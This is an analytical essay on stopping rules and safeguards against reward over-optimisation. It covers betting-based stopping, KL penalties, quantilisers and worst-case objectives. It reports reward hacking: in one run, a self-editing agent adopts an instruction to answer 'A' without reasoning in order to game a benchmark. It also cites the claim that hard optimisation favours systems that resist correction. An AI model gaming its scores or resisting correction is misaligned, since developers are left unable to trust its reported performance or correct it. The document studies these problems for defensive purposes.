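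The gains in a real run can also give no sign of trouble. In the legal experiment, the proxy was still rising in the second half of training, when it averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. Sahoo and Shenk estimate that the model gained about 1.1 units of proxy reward with no matching improvement. If the near-zero correlation between the two rewards is even a rough guide to cos θ, then θ was close to 90 degrees, and the geometric rule would have stopped training almost immediately.

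The distance moved is hard to measure too. A developer can estimate an occupancy measure by running the policy many times, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that this may take a lot of resources and give noisy results. For a language model, each possible text so far is a separate state, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion states for two-token texts alone. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) avoids listing the states by training a discriminator, a model that estimates how much more often the tuned policy visits a given state and action than a reference policy does. Its guarantees depend on the error in those estimates.

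### A drift cost in multi-turn tool use

A related stopping point doesn't require measuring an angle. In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study language models that complete tasks over several turns by calling tools. They train the model's response at one selected turn instead of the whole conversation. In one kind of task, a tool the model needs becomes available only partway through. Training the response just after that point raised accuracy from 14 to 28.3 per cent, while training the response just before it lowered accuracy to 9.5 per cent.

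Training one response can change the others, because the same parameters produce all of them. Let p be the gain in average return if the updated model handled only the selected turn and the old model handled the rest. In practice the updated model handles every turn, so the real gain may be smaller than p. Chen and colleagues prove that the real gain differs from p by at most R × √(2D), where R is the largest possible size of the return and D is the total KL divergence between the new and old models at the other turns.

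The real gain is therefore at least p − κδ, where δ is √D and κ is √2 × R. If p rises smoothly with δ but ever more slowly, this guaranteed gain is largest where one more unit of δ adds exactly κ to p. Beyond that point, p may still be rising, but the possible loss from drift rises faster.

Suppose returns lie between −1 and 1, which makes κ 1.41, and suppose p = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−10δ)). The best stopping point is δ = 0.126, where p is 0.36 and the guaranteed gain is 0.18. At δ = 0.34, p has risen to 0.48, but the guaranteed gain has fallen almost to zero.

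By the same kind of bound, p is at most R × √(2D′), where D′ is the KL divergence at the selected turn. The guarantee can therefore be positive only if training has changed the selected response more than all the others combined. When it isn't positive, the update may still be good, because the bound uses the worst case for every change elsewhere.

As in the geometric rule, the threshold applies to the gain per unit of distance, but here the distance is the square root of a KL divergence. The danger also differs, because Chen and colleagues compare two ways of calculating the same return. Their bound protects against side effects of training, but not against a return that fails to measure what people want. They describe the drift results as conditional. In their main comparison, they stopped every run at step 30 instead of at the calculated optimum.

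That comparison does include a case where a much higher training score brought little improvement on the separate benchmark. On tasks with a missing piece of information, training on whole conversations reached 0.997 on the training environment's own validation, against 0.77 for training a single response. On the benchmark, the score rose from 43.5 per cent to 45 with whole-conversation training and to 47.3 with single-response training. The benchmark had only 200 tasks and the whole-conversation result comes from one run, so the difference between the two methods there could easily be chance.

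*EPIG-Tree* (2026) applies a marginal rule to training in which a model explores several branches from the same point. It adds branches until the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. When the reward is a proxy, which may be wrong, it also subtracts a penalty from the benefit, based on Gao and colleagues' curves. With d again as the square root of the KL divergence, the penalty is βd² for selection among branches and βd log d for updates like those in reinforcement learning. If the benefit is αd, the corrected gain for selection is αd − βd², which matches Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve. The paper describes the penalty as theoretically motivated and says it still needs testing with larger proxy rewards. A developer would also have to estimate β from measurements of the goal.

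## Deciding when a self-editing agent should stop, and which version to keep

A developer who lets an agent rewrite its own instructions rarely knows the angle between the score and the goal, and has no obvious way to measure how far an edit moves the agent. But the loop tests every proposed edit on the same validation questions, so she can see which answers each edit fixed and which it broke. She can also save every version, so she has to decide which one to use as well as when to stop.

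These agents differ in what they edit. According to the survey *Work Agents* (2026), a system called GEPA revises prompts using records of earlier attempts, AFlow searches over ways of connecting several model calls into a workflow, and Meta-Harness modifies the program code around the model. Other systems edit a skill document, which is written advice that the agent follows. None of these systems changes the underlying language model.

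### A clinical agent that stopped finding cases

The Clinical Augmented Intelligence group at Massachusetts General Hospital built a system that repeatedly rewrote its own prompts for detecting symptoms in patients. The group's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes tests on shortness of breath (present in 23 per cent of the patients), chest pain (12 per cent) and brain fog from long COVID (3 per cent).

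Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system found, swung between 1.0 and 0.0 from one iteration to the next. The swings were worse for rarer symptoms. For brain fog, the system reached 95 per cent accuracy without finding any cases. Among 1,000 patients, 30 would have brain fog, and the system would make 50 mistakes by missing all 30 cases and raising 20 false alarms. A program that always answered "no" would make only 30 mistakes.

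A patience rule would work poorly on a score like this. If sensitivity alternates between 0 and 1, every second gain is the largest possible, so a rule that waits for two small gains in a row never stops the loop. Some of the swings may be noise, because rare symptoms leave few cases to test on. A validation set of 200 patients would include only about six with brain fog, and each of them would change sensitivity by 17 percentage points.

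The group tried two remedies. The first was a "guiding agent" that watched the loop and redirected it when the results went wrong, but this made the swings larger. When the system had become too cautious, the guiding agent pushed it to find more cases. The system then reported too many, and the next correction made it too cautious again.

In the second, a "selector agent" picked the best version from all the iterations after the loop had finished. This prevented the collapse. The selected version beat a list of search terms compiled by experts by 7 per cent on chest pain and by 331 per cent on brain fog. If the score has a maximum of 1, the experts' list can't have scored more than 0.23 on brain fog, so the larger gain was measured against a low baseline.

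MGH CLAI concludes that developers should let an unstable process run and then pick the best outcome. That seems reasonable when the versions differ as much as these did, but it saves no effort, since every iteration still has to run. The choice also depends on the score used to make it. The highest of many scores is partly due to luck, as with the 40 equally good candidates. The group wants to develop selection criteria beyond scores on the development data.

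### Betting that the improvement is over

Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, propose a method for deciding, while the loop is running, when to stop and which version to keep. Their loop replaces the current version with a round's candidate only if the candidate answers more of the n validation questions correctly.

The current version's score stays flat whenever the loop rejects a candidate, so a plateau doesn't show whether the candidates are nearly good enough or terrible. Yin and colleagues therefore use the results of every candidate, including the rejected ones.

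1. For each question, record X = +1 if the candidate fixes a wrong answer, −1 if it breaks a right one, and 0 if nothing changes. The average of these is the candidate's gain.
2. Choose the smallest gain worth another round, ε. In the main experiments this is 0.01, or one percentage point. The method tests the hypothesis that candidates still have an expected gain of at least ε.
3. Open a bet against this hypothesis with a wealth of 1. Each question multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(ε − X), where λ is a stake between 0 and 0.5.
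4. Open another bet in every new round, and keep the old ones running.
5. Raise an alarm and stop the loop when the wealth of any bet reaches 1/δ. With δ at 0.05, this is 20.
6. Find the bet with the most wealth. The round in which it opened is the estimated change point, where worthwhile improvement ended. Return the version that the loop held just before that round.

PACE also uses betting, but to decide whether to accept one edit rather than whether to end the loop. Its wealth grows when a new version wins, whereas the wealth here grows when candidates fail to improve.

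The table shows an invented run with 200 questions and a constant stake of 0.4. A fixed answer multiplies the wealth by 0.604, a broken one by 1.404 and an unchanged one by 1.004. The last factor is barely above 1, but 200 unchanged answers more than double the wealth.

| Round | Fixed | Broken | Gain (points) | Bet opened in round 1 | Bet opened in round 2 | Bet opened in round 3 | Bet opened in round 4 |
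|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 5.0 | 0.01 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 1.3 | – | – |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | −1.5 | 0.06 | 5.7 | 4.3 | – |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | −1.5 | 0.28 | 29.1 | 22.0 | 5.1 |

The first bet loses 99 per cent of its wealth in the good opening round and would need several more bad rounds to recover, which is why the method keeps opening new bets. In round 4, the bets opened in rounds 2 and 3 both reach a wealth above 20, so the loop stops. The bet from round 2 has the most wealth, so the developer gets back the version from the end of round 1.

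A plain patience rule with k = 3 and ε = 1 point would have stopped this loop in the same round. The two rules differ more when the results are mixed. If a candidate fixes five answers and breaks two, its gain of 1.5 points could easily be noise. The patience rule would reset its counter to zero, while an open bet would lose about two thirds of its wealth and continue.

In their main experiments, Yin and colleagues set each bet's stake based on the results since that bet opened, and raised the stake when candidates had been failing consistently. They also tried a simpler version that averages three bets with fixed stakes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

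### What the guarantee covers

If every candidate has an expected gain of at least ε, the method runs for at least 1/δ rounds on average before a false alarm. The proof assumes results on different questions are independent, given everything that happened before the candidate's test. It also assumes the method sets each stake before receiving the results that stake applies to.

With δ at 0.05, the guaranteed average is 20 rounds, which is a weak guarantee for a loop with a budget of 40. The same proof shows that each bet has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching a value of 20 while the edits remain worthwhile. But a new bet opens every round, so the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 20 per cent over the first four rounds, and this argument gives no limit from round 20 onwards.

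Under a second theorem, the estimated change point is probably close to the true one, with an error bound that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. This theorem needs stronger assumptions. The stake must be the same throughout, and the wealth must tend to shrink before the change point and grow after it, by at least some fixed margin in each round. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a loop that stalls and then finds a useful new kind of edit, or the varying stakes used in the main experiments. However, fixed and varying stakes gave the same change point in all ten settings where Yin and colleagues compared them.

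Both theorems are about gains on the validation questions. If the loop overfits to those questions, its candidates may keep gaining more than ε on them while doing no better on new questions, and letting the loop continue would still be correct by the method's standard.

The method can also react faster when there are more questions. If candidates leave every answer unchanged, an alarm takes about log(1/δ) / (n × log(1 + λε)) rounds. With the largest allowed stake, that is about 3 rounds for 200 questions and 25 rounds for 24 questions.

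### Fewer tokens, similar accuracy

Yin and colleagues ran their main tests on SkillOpt, a system that edits a skill document, with the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash. They compared the version their method returned with the one the full run would have selected.

| | SearchQA | GSM8K | OfficeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation questions | 200 | 200 | 24 |
| Round of alarm / full budget | 4 / 40 | 4 / 40 | 8 / 16 |
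| Version returned | round 1 | round 1 | round 4 |
| Tokens saved | 91.6% | 89.8% | 48.4% |
| Unseen questions | 1,400 | 500 | 172 |
| Accuracy before any edits | 77.21% | 84.00% | 14.53% |
| Accuracy after full run | 82.00% | 98.20% | 33.72% |
| Accuracy of returned version | 82.43% | 97.40% | 32.56% |
| 95% interval for the difference (points) | −1.10 to 1.96 | −1.91 to 0.31 | −8.72 to 6.39 |

SearchQA is the clearest success. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round, and the remaining 39 rounds brought no measurable improvement on unseen questions. The OfficeQA result is much less certain because its interval includes a possible loss of almost 9 points, nearly half of the full run's gain.

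The OfficeQA alarm also shows that some candidates broke answers that the current version got right. With 24 questions, eight rounds of unchanged answers would have raised the wealth to no more than 2.6, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the returned version scored slightly lower than the full run with all three language models tested, by 0.8, 1.6 and 1.2 points. None of these differences is statistically significant alone. The average loss is 1.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.3 to 2.1 if the models' errors are treated as independent. The three models answered the same questions, so the true interval may be wider. Stopping early therefore probably lowered the score on GSM8K, but only by about the smallest gain worth having under the chosen ε, and it saved 85 to 93 per cent of the tokens.

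The method seems fairly robust to its settings. When Yin and colleagues varied ε from 0.002 to 0.05 and δ from 0.01 to 0.10, the alarm on SearchQA came between rounds 3 and 10, but the estimated change point was always round 2, so a stricter setting would have used more tokens and returned the same version. With 100 validation questions instead of 200, the alarm came one or two rounds later and the loop still saved more than 85 per cent of the tokens. With GEPA in place of SkillOpt, the loop saved an estimated 66 to 74 per cent, and accuracy was practically the same as after the full run.

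Yin and colleagues also checked a case where stopping would have been a mistake. On SpreadsheetBench, validation accuracy rose from 37.5 to 70 per cent over 16 rounds, with some gains as late as round 11, and their method raised no alarm. They cite this run as an example of an apparent plateau followed by further improvement, where a rule based on the current version's score could stop too early. But they compared their method only with running the full budget, so it is hard to say how much better it is than a patience rule.

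### An exploit in round 16

The LiveMath run comes closest to the kind of failure a stopping rule should prevent. SkillOpt made a real improvement early on, then little progress for many rounds. In round 16, it accepted a skill document that told the model to answer "A" without reasoning. The right answer was "A" unusually often in this benchmark, so measured accuracy jumped.

The alarm came in round 8, with an estimated change point of round 2, so the developer would have received the version from round 1 and never reached the exploit. A developer who ran all 16 rounds and picked the version with the highest validation score, the approach that worked for the clinical agent, would probably have chosen the exploit.

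Yin and colleagues say that their method does not identify reward hacking, and that it stopped because worthwhile improvement had already ended. This protected the developer because the exploit appeared only afterwards. If the exploit had appeared in round 3 and fixed, say, five of the 18 validation questions, a bet at the highest stake would have lost more than 95 per cent of its wealth, and the loop would have adopted the exploit and continued. When later candidates failed to beat it, the method would probably have placed the change point just after round 3 and returned the exploit as the best version.

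The run is also a single case with a very small validation set. A skill document that makes the agent always answer "A" would be useless on a test with evenly distributed answers, but Yin and colleagues don't report the run's accuracy on unseen questions, so the size of the damage is unknown.

### Comparing drafts instead of scores

A loop can also stop when its output stops changing, which requires no score. Shrivastava (2026) tested this in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, using a simpler loop that revises an answer instead of the agent. One model writes an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises it, for up to six rounds.

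After each round, a small program turns the draft into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two drafts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so drafts with the same meaning have a distance near zero. The loop stops when two distances in a row are below 0.06, which takes three similar drafts.

For the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", the distances between successive drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped after the fourth draft. The correct answer is "no", but by then the agent's answer had grown from 16 words to 162.

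Shrivastava ran the loop on 60 questions that require facts from more than one document and compared several ways of stopping. Quality is a weighted average of four ratings by a language model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when drafts are similar | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always stop after three drafts | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
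| Keep the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Also check the quality rating each round | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Pick the highest-rated draft | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The similarity rule saved 38 per cent of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but a formal test could not rule out a loss of more than 0.02. The more serious problem is that the first draft was at least as good as the sixth, so any rule that stopped the loop sooner would have looked like a success. These results don't show that the rule would stop at the right time when revision does help.

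The rule that also checked quality stopped earlier but cost more than twice as much as running all six rounds, because it required a rating in every round. A developer who sets ε from the cost of a round should include the cost of measuring the gain.

The last row is what Shrivastava calls an oracle, which always picks the draft with the highest rating. He concludes that deciding when to stop is easy and deciding which round is best is much harder. But the oracle's drafts were picked and scored using the same noisy ratings. If the six drafts were equally good and the ratings had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.09, picking the highest would appear to gain about 0.115, because the highest of six independent normal scores is on average 1.27 standard deviations above their mean. The real advantage of picking the best draft could therefore be much smaller than it appears in the table.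 A second set of ratings for the chosen drafts would help to settle this.

### Forecasting a fall in the score

The clinical agent's swings raise another possibility, which is to stop when the score seems likely to drop. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, include a rule of this kind in a set of safeguards for models that repeatedly revise their own answers. The loop stops when the first of these conditions holds:

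- quality has changed by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row
- the estimated risk of regression exceeds a threshold
- an answer violates every constraint it was supposed to satisfy
- the answers have drifted too far from the original ones, in meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical distribution
- the loop has reached its maximum number of cycles, usually 15 to 20.

Regression here means that the next score is lower than the best so far by more than some margin. To estimate the risk of this, the method fits a straight line to the earlier scores and extends it by one cycle to forecast the next score. The risk is then Φ((best score − margin − forecast) / σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the earlier scores and Φ is the same normal-curve area as in the formula for expected improvement. If the line slopes clearly downwards, the method adds an extra amount to the risk.

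Suppose the scores so far are 0.60, 0.70, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.70, and the margin is 0.05. The score has fallen twice in a row and is more than 0.05 below its best. But the line still slopes upwards because of the early improvement, so the forecast for the next cycle is 0.776 and the estimated risk is about 25 per cent. The loop would continue, because this is below the risk threshold of 0.803 that Sahoo and colleagues report. With scores of 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.62, the risk would be 99 per cent even before adding the extra amount for the downward slope, and the loop would stop.

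The rule can therefore be slow to react to a peak that follows a rapid rise. It also forecasts the measured score, so it could not have detected the LiveMath exploit, which raised that score. The drift limit might do better, since an answer of "A" looks very different from a page of reasoning. But a large improvement in the reasoning might also look like drift.

Sahoo and colleagues tested the safeguards with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 63 programming tasks, 63 mathematics tasks and 63 questions about common misconceptions. Quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 on programming and from 0.689 to 0.805 on mathematics, but only from 0.678 to 0.704 on the misconception questions. All 170 constraint violations occurred on the misconception questions, and in more than half of these violations the model had made something up.

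The experiment included no run without the safeguards, so it can't show how much they contributed. It is also unclear whether the stopping rules stopped anything. Sahoo and colleagues say in one place that 91.5 per cent of the tasks converged within the limit and in another that 27.5 per cent did. They also count 3,780 cycles, which is exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks. If most of the loops had stopped when they converged, after about eight cycles on average, the total should have been much lower.

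### Leaving the decision to the model

Some developers ask the language model whether it has finished. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, studied how six models from 2024 and 2025 make this decision. Each started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before every conversation. It could draft a new prompt, test it in conversations, and then either adopt it or declare that no further change was worthwhile.

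Stroganov gave each model one of three instructions: do whatever you like, make yourself happier, or make yourself better. He ran each combination three times, for 54 runs in total, with a normal limit of 20 versions.

| Model | Runs in which it declared itself finished | Average final version | Drafts rejected | Test conversations per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 71.6% | 14.1 |
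| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 68.2% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 18.1% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 15.8% | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 43.8% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 3.6% | 2.8 |

The choice of model mattered more than the instruction, though the instruction had some effect. Models declared themselves finished in 15 of 18 runs when they could do whatever they liked, but in only 7 of 18 when asked to become better. (Grok-4 had no real chance to finish in three of those runs, which ended at a technical limit after 18 or 19 versions.)

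Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still didn't stop. The prompts stayed at about 200 to 300 words while the wording kept changing. Between versions 49 and 50, for example, the model kept the same eight sections but replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering", which it justified as a "remarkable evolution".

To find out whether such edits changed anything, Stroganov took test questions from the runs in which models tried to become better and generated new answers under the prompts from before and after an edit. The same language model then judged which answer was better, without being told which prompt had produced each one. Stroganov presented each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if it was the same both times.

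| Model | Later prompt better | Earlier prompt better | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Stroganov takes the last row to mean that GPT-4o's edits made no difference to its answers. That may be right, but GPT-4o was also the judge, and its preference changed with the order of the answers in all 20 comparisons. A judge that always favours the first answer, or always the second, would produce the same row even if one prompt were much better. The GPT-5.1 result suggests that its edits did more harm than good. But if the edits were neutral, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would still occur about 23 per cent of the time.

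Most of the improvement in the Claude models came from the first prompt they wrote. They made only six later changes in these runs, and comparisons of those changes split evenly between better, worse and no consistent preference. This is some evidence that they were right to stop early, but it rests on a few edits and the models' own judgement. The study had no independent score, so it can't show whether a better prompt existed.

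In 631 notes about adopting, testing or stopping, Stroganov found no case where any model considered that a difference between two prompts might be due to chance, or repeated a test to check. The Claude models may have stopped at a sensible point, but without the kind of evidence that Yin and colleagues require.

An independent score makes it easier to see when a model stops too soon. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling*, Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi (2025) asked language models to speed up programs by rearranging their loops. The model proposed a change, and a compiler checked that the change was valid and reported how fast the new program ran. The model could stop whenever it found no other change worth trying.

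The agent often stopped too early, sometimes just after finding a large speed-up, apparently to avoid the risk of making things worse, and sometimes after several failures. When Merouani and colleagues told it to keep going, the results generally improved. Starting again from scratch also helped. A single run made programs 2.66 times as fast on average, while the best of five runs made them 3.54 times as fast.

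Picking the fastest version is fairly safe in this system, because the compiler accepts a change only if it can prove the program will still compute the same results. Merouani and colleagues also tried letting the model rewrite the code directly, and compared the new program's output with the original's on one standard input. Of the programs that passed this check and ran faster, 17.6 per cent gave wrong results on a second, random input. A developer who kept the fastest program that passed the check would therefore sometimes have kept a broken one.

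## Limits that do not depend on the size of the gain

A developer can also set a limit on tuning before it starts, regardless of the gains. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers of general-purpose AI have to do this, because nobody can locate the point where performance on the real goal starts to fall until the system has passed it.

### The case for a limit set in advance

The argument has four steps.

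1. Training never produces exactly the system that its objective describes. A model has limited capacity, learns from a finite sample and stops short of the best possible settings. (Early stopping is a deliberate version of the last of these.)
2. The objective isn't quite what the developer wants either, because nobody can write human preferences down as a complete formula.
3. Whether hard optimisation then helps or hurts depends on how heavy the tail of the error is compared with the tail of the goal. Without a formula for the goal, nobody can work this out.
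4. The breaking point is therefore unknown in advance, and the developer needs a limit that doesn't rely on knowing it.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they show only that some error exists. The basketball coach's score also contained error, yet selecting more strictly on it never hurt her team when the distributions were normal.

The third step is weaker. People can judge whether an answer is good without a formula for goodness, so a developer can sometimes measure how the goal changes with tuning and extrapolate. Gao and colleagues did this for best-of-n sampling. However, they had a gold model that could score answers easily, and no such forecast covers errors too rare to appear in the sample. *Take Goodhart Seriously* also calls a decline in the goal a "plausible default", although it accepts that the theorems behind this cover only specific families of distributions.

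In many loops, a developer could find the breaking point by passing it and then restore a saved version. With a capable enough system, that may be impossible, because according to the paper, hard optimisation favours systems that keep themselves running and resist correction. Someone who doubts this would still want a limit set in advance for a loop with irreversible effects, but not for every loop.

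The paper suggests either stopping early enough to leave a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity. It doesn't say how large the margin should be, and it is hard to see how it could, since the margin is measured back from a breaking point that the paper assumes is unknown. Restricting capacity may not help much either, since Gao and colleagues' larger language model peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one. Setting a usable limit requires knowing something other than the breaking point.

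### A penalty on distance

A limit could be based on knowledge that the starting model behaves acceptably, which a KL penalty relies on. The strength of the penalty is the number that multiplies the KL divergence, which most papers call β. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model usually receives its score at the end of an answer, but the penalty applies to each token, based on how much more likely that token is than it was under the starting model.

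Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the best solution as the starting model tilted towards high-scoring answers. The tilt multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(M/w), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives an ordinary answer 90 per cent of the time, with a score and a goal value both equal to 0, and a good answer 9.9 per cent of the time, with both equal to 1. The remaining 0.1 per cent of answers are exploits, which score 3 but have a goal value of −2.

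| Penalty strength (w) | Share of exploits | Average score (M) | Average goal (G) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.95 | −0.04 | 1.20 |
| 0.25 | 96% | 2.92 | −1.89 | 6.55 |

The goal is highest when w is about 0.8, but the developer would need to measure the goal to find that out.

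In an idealised loop, choosing the strength of this penalty is exactly equivalent to choosing when to stop. Suppose a loop with no penalty multiplies every answer's probability by e^(0.1 × M) in each round and then rescales. After 10 rounds the total factor is e^M, the same as for a penalty with w = 1. After 20 rounds it is e^(2M), the same as for w = 0.5.

Real training only approximates this. Gao and colleagues' penalised runs did behave like runs stopped early, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also found that the way the penalty is loosened can affect the result. It compared two methods that work in stages. One kept the original model as the reference and divided w by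 2, then 3, and so on. The other kept w fixed but reset the reference to the current model at each stage. In theory both give the same result, but the resets worked better, perhaps because they kept the model near good answers it had already found.

KL divergence is also a crude measure of danger. As Gao and colleagues point out, some changes to a model increase it a lot without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change could alter the model's behaviour substantially. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that under a KL penalty the gold score rose consistently only near the starting model. The paper's own method restricts the model to the kinds of answer that the reward model can score reliably, and it avoided over-optimisation farther from the starting model.

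*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the KL penalty narrows the search but does not correct the faulty score. The paper adds that some recent reasoning models did well without one. At least one of those models used rule-based rewards, so its success is weak evidence about learned reward models.

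### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to stay close to known behaviour. Her quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human would probably take. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her main result, that a quantiliser with q = 0.1 causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as an action drawn at random from the trusted distribution.

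The proof is short. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and let c(a) be its hidden cost, which is zero or more. The quantiliser gives each action in the top fraction a probability of D(a)/q and every other action zero. (An action on the boundary gets something in between.) So no action is more than 1/q times as likely as before, a step that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out as a lemma. Multiplying each probability by its cost and adding up gives:

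expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution

Suppose a company trusts the replies its staff write to customers, but one reply in 1,000 makes a false promise that costs £200. The average hidden cost is £0.20 a reply. If customers like the false promises, all of these replies may fall in the top 10 per cent by satisfaction score. A program that picks at random from that tenth will then choose a false promise 1 per cent of the time, at an average cost of £2 a reply, which is exactly the limit. If it picks from the top 1 per cent instead (q = 0.01), the average cost could be £20. Always picking the highest-scoring reply could cost the company £200 every time.

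Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap, because an answer is at most n times as likely to appear among n draws as in a single draw, but the quantiliser gets a higher average score for the same cap. If scores are normally distributed, the top 10 per cent average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 10 averages 1.54.

A KL penalty caps something else. It restrains the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, whereas the quantiliser limits the ratio itself. In the penalty table, the exploit is nearly 200 times as likely at w = 0.5 as it was before tuning. *When to use quantilization* warns of a worse case, an agent that picks the single action with the best combination of score and log-probability. The action it settles on could have an unlimited hidden cost. (A model trained with a KL penalty spreads its choices over many answers, so this doesn't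 apply to it directly.)

To choose q, a developer needs an estimate of k, the average hidden harm under the trusted distribution. The guaranteed result is the average score of the top fraction q minus k/q. If scores are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.05, the guarantee is 0.7 for q = 0.5, 1.3 for q = 0.1 and −2.3 for q = 0.01. The best q is close to 0.1, which the developer can calculate without measuring any gains.

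The guarantee assumes that hidden effects can be very bad but not very good. Carey shows that if large hidden harms and large hidden benefits are both possible, the trusted distribution may look harmless only because the two balance, and the quantiliser might discard the actions with the benefits. Imitating the trusted distribution is then the only strategy with any guarantee. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, either pure imitation or pure maximisation gives a better guarantee than quantilising.

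Repetition is a particular problem for tuning loops, because a loop that quantilises with q = 0.1 in each of ten rounds can make a given sequence of choices up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be without quantilising. If the harm depends on how the choices combine, the cap therefore has to cover the whole run. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to whole policies in environments with a finite number of states, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

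Carey tested quantilisers in three simple simulations. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the goal was to stay up and move forward. In all three, the program that maximised the score exploited it and did badly on the goal, and the quantilisers did better. But plain imitation did slightly better still in two of the three, which fits poorly with the abstract's claim that quantilisation "outperforms baselines". The clear success was the hopping robot with q = 0.01, but the theory offers a guarantee only for another task, a pinball game, where imitation did better.

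### Planning for the worst goal within an angle

A developer may have no trusted distribution but still know roughly how far the score and the goal can differ, measured as an angle, θ. Karwowski and colleagues used this angle to derive a stopping condition that finds the best point along one training path. Their Proposition 4 uses the same angle to find the policy with the highest worst-case true reward among all possible policies.

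Treat each policy as an arrow from a fixed zero point. One part of the arrow runs along the proxy's direction and raises the proxy. The other part runs at right angles to it, where the proxy is silent but the true reward could be falling. The worst possible true reward leans directly away from this second part, so the objective is:

proxy reward − tan θ × proxy's length × length of the part at right angles

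In the example of the assistant that answers briefly or at length, tan θ is 0.75. Compared with the coin-flip policy, always answering at length raises the proxy by 2.00 but incurs a penalty of 0.75, for a total of 1.25. Answering all the complex questions and two thirds of the simple ones at length raises the proxy by only 1.67, but it incurs no penalty and is the best policy under this objective.

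The stopping rule reached the same policy, but only because training started from a coin flip. If training had started from a policy that gives long answers to 90 per cent of simple questions and 20 per cent of complex ones, steepest ascent would have continued to the corner without the true reward ever falling, so the rule would not have stopped it. The true reward would have ended at 2.00, compared with 2.33 for the policy that the worst-case objective selects from any starting point.

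This caution can rule out the policy users would like most, which is to give long answers to complex questions and short answers to simple ones. That policy has a true reward of 3.00, but the worst-case objective scores it at −0.50, below a coin flip, because it would be a bad choice under a different goal within the same angle. The objective also requires the same bound on θ as the stopping rule, and fails in the same way if the bound is too low. Karwowski and colleagues show that the objective has no false peaks where an optimiser could get stuck, but their experiments tested only the stopping rule.

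### Measuring the goal now and then

Periodic checks don't require a theory of how the score fails. The developer measures the goal directly every few rounds, for instance by asking readers to judge a sample of answers, and stops optimising when the result falls.

In the padding example, the goal peaked at 0.800 after round 3. If the developer checked it every two rounds, she would see 0.765, 0.782 and then 0.698. She would halt after round 6 and restore the version from round 4, losing only 0.018. If she checked every six rounds, she would halt after round 12 and restore the version from round 6, losing 0.10. In general, if the goal has a single peak and can fall by at most d per round, she loses at most m × d by checking every m rounds. If she can't restore old versions, she can lose twice that, so she needs to check more often.

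Frequent checks require many judgements because the results are noisy. If readers find about 80 per cent of answers acceptable, each check needs about 500 judgements before a fall of 5 points is twice its standard error, and 3,200 for a fall of 2 points. Checks of this size can also miss rare but serious failures. If one answer in 10,000 is an exploit, a sample of 500 has a 95 per cent chance of containing none.

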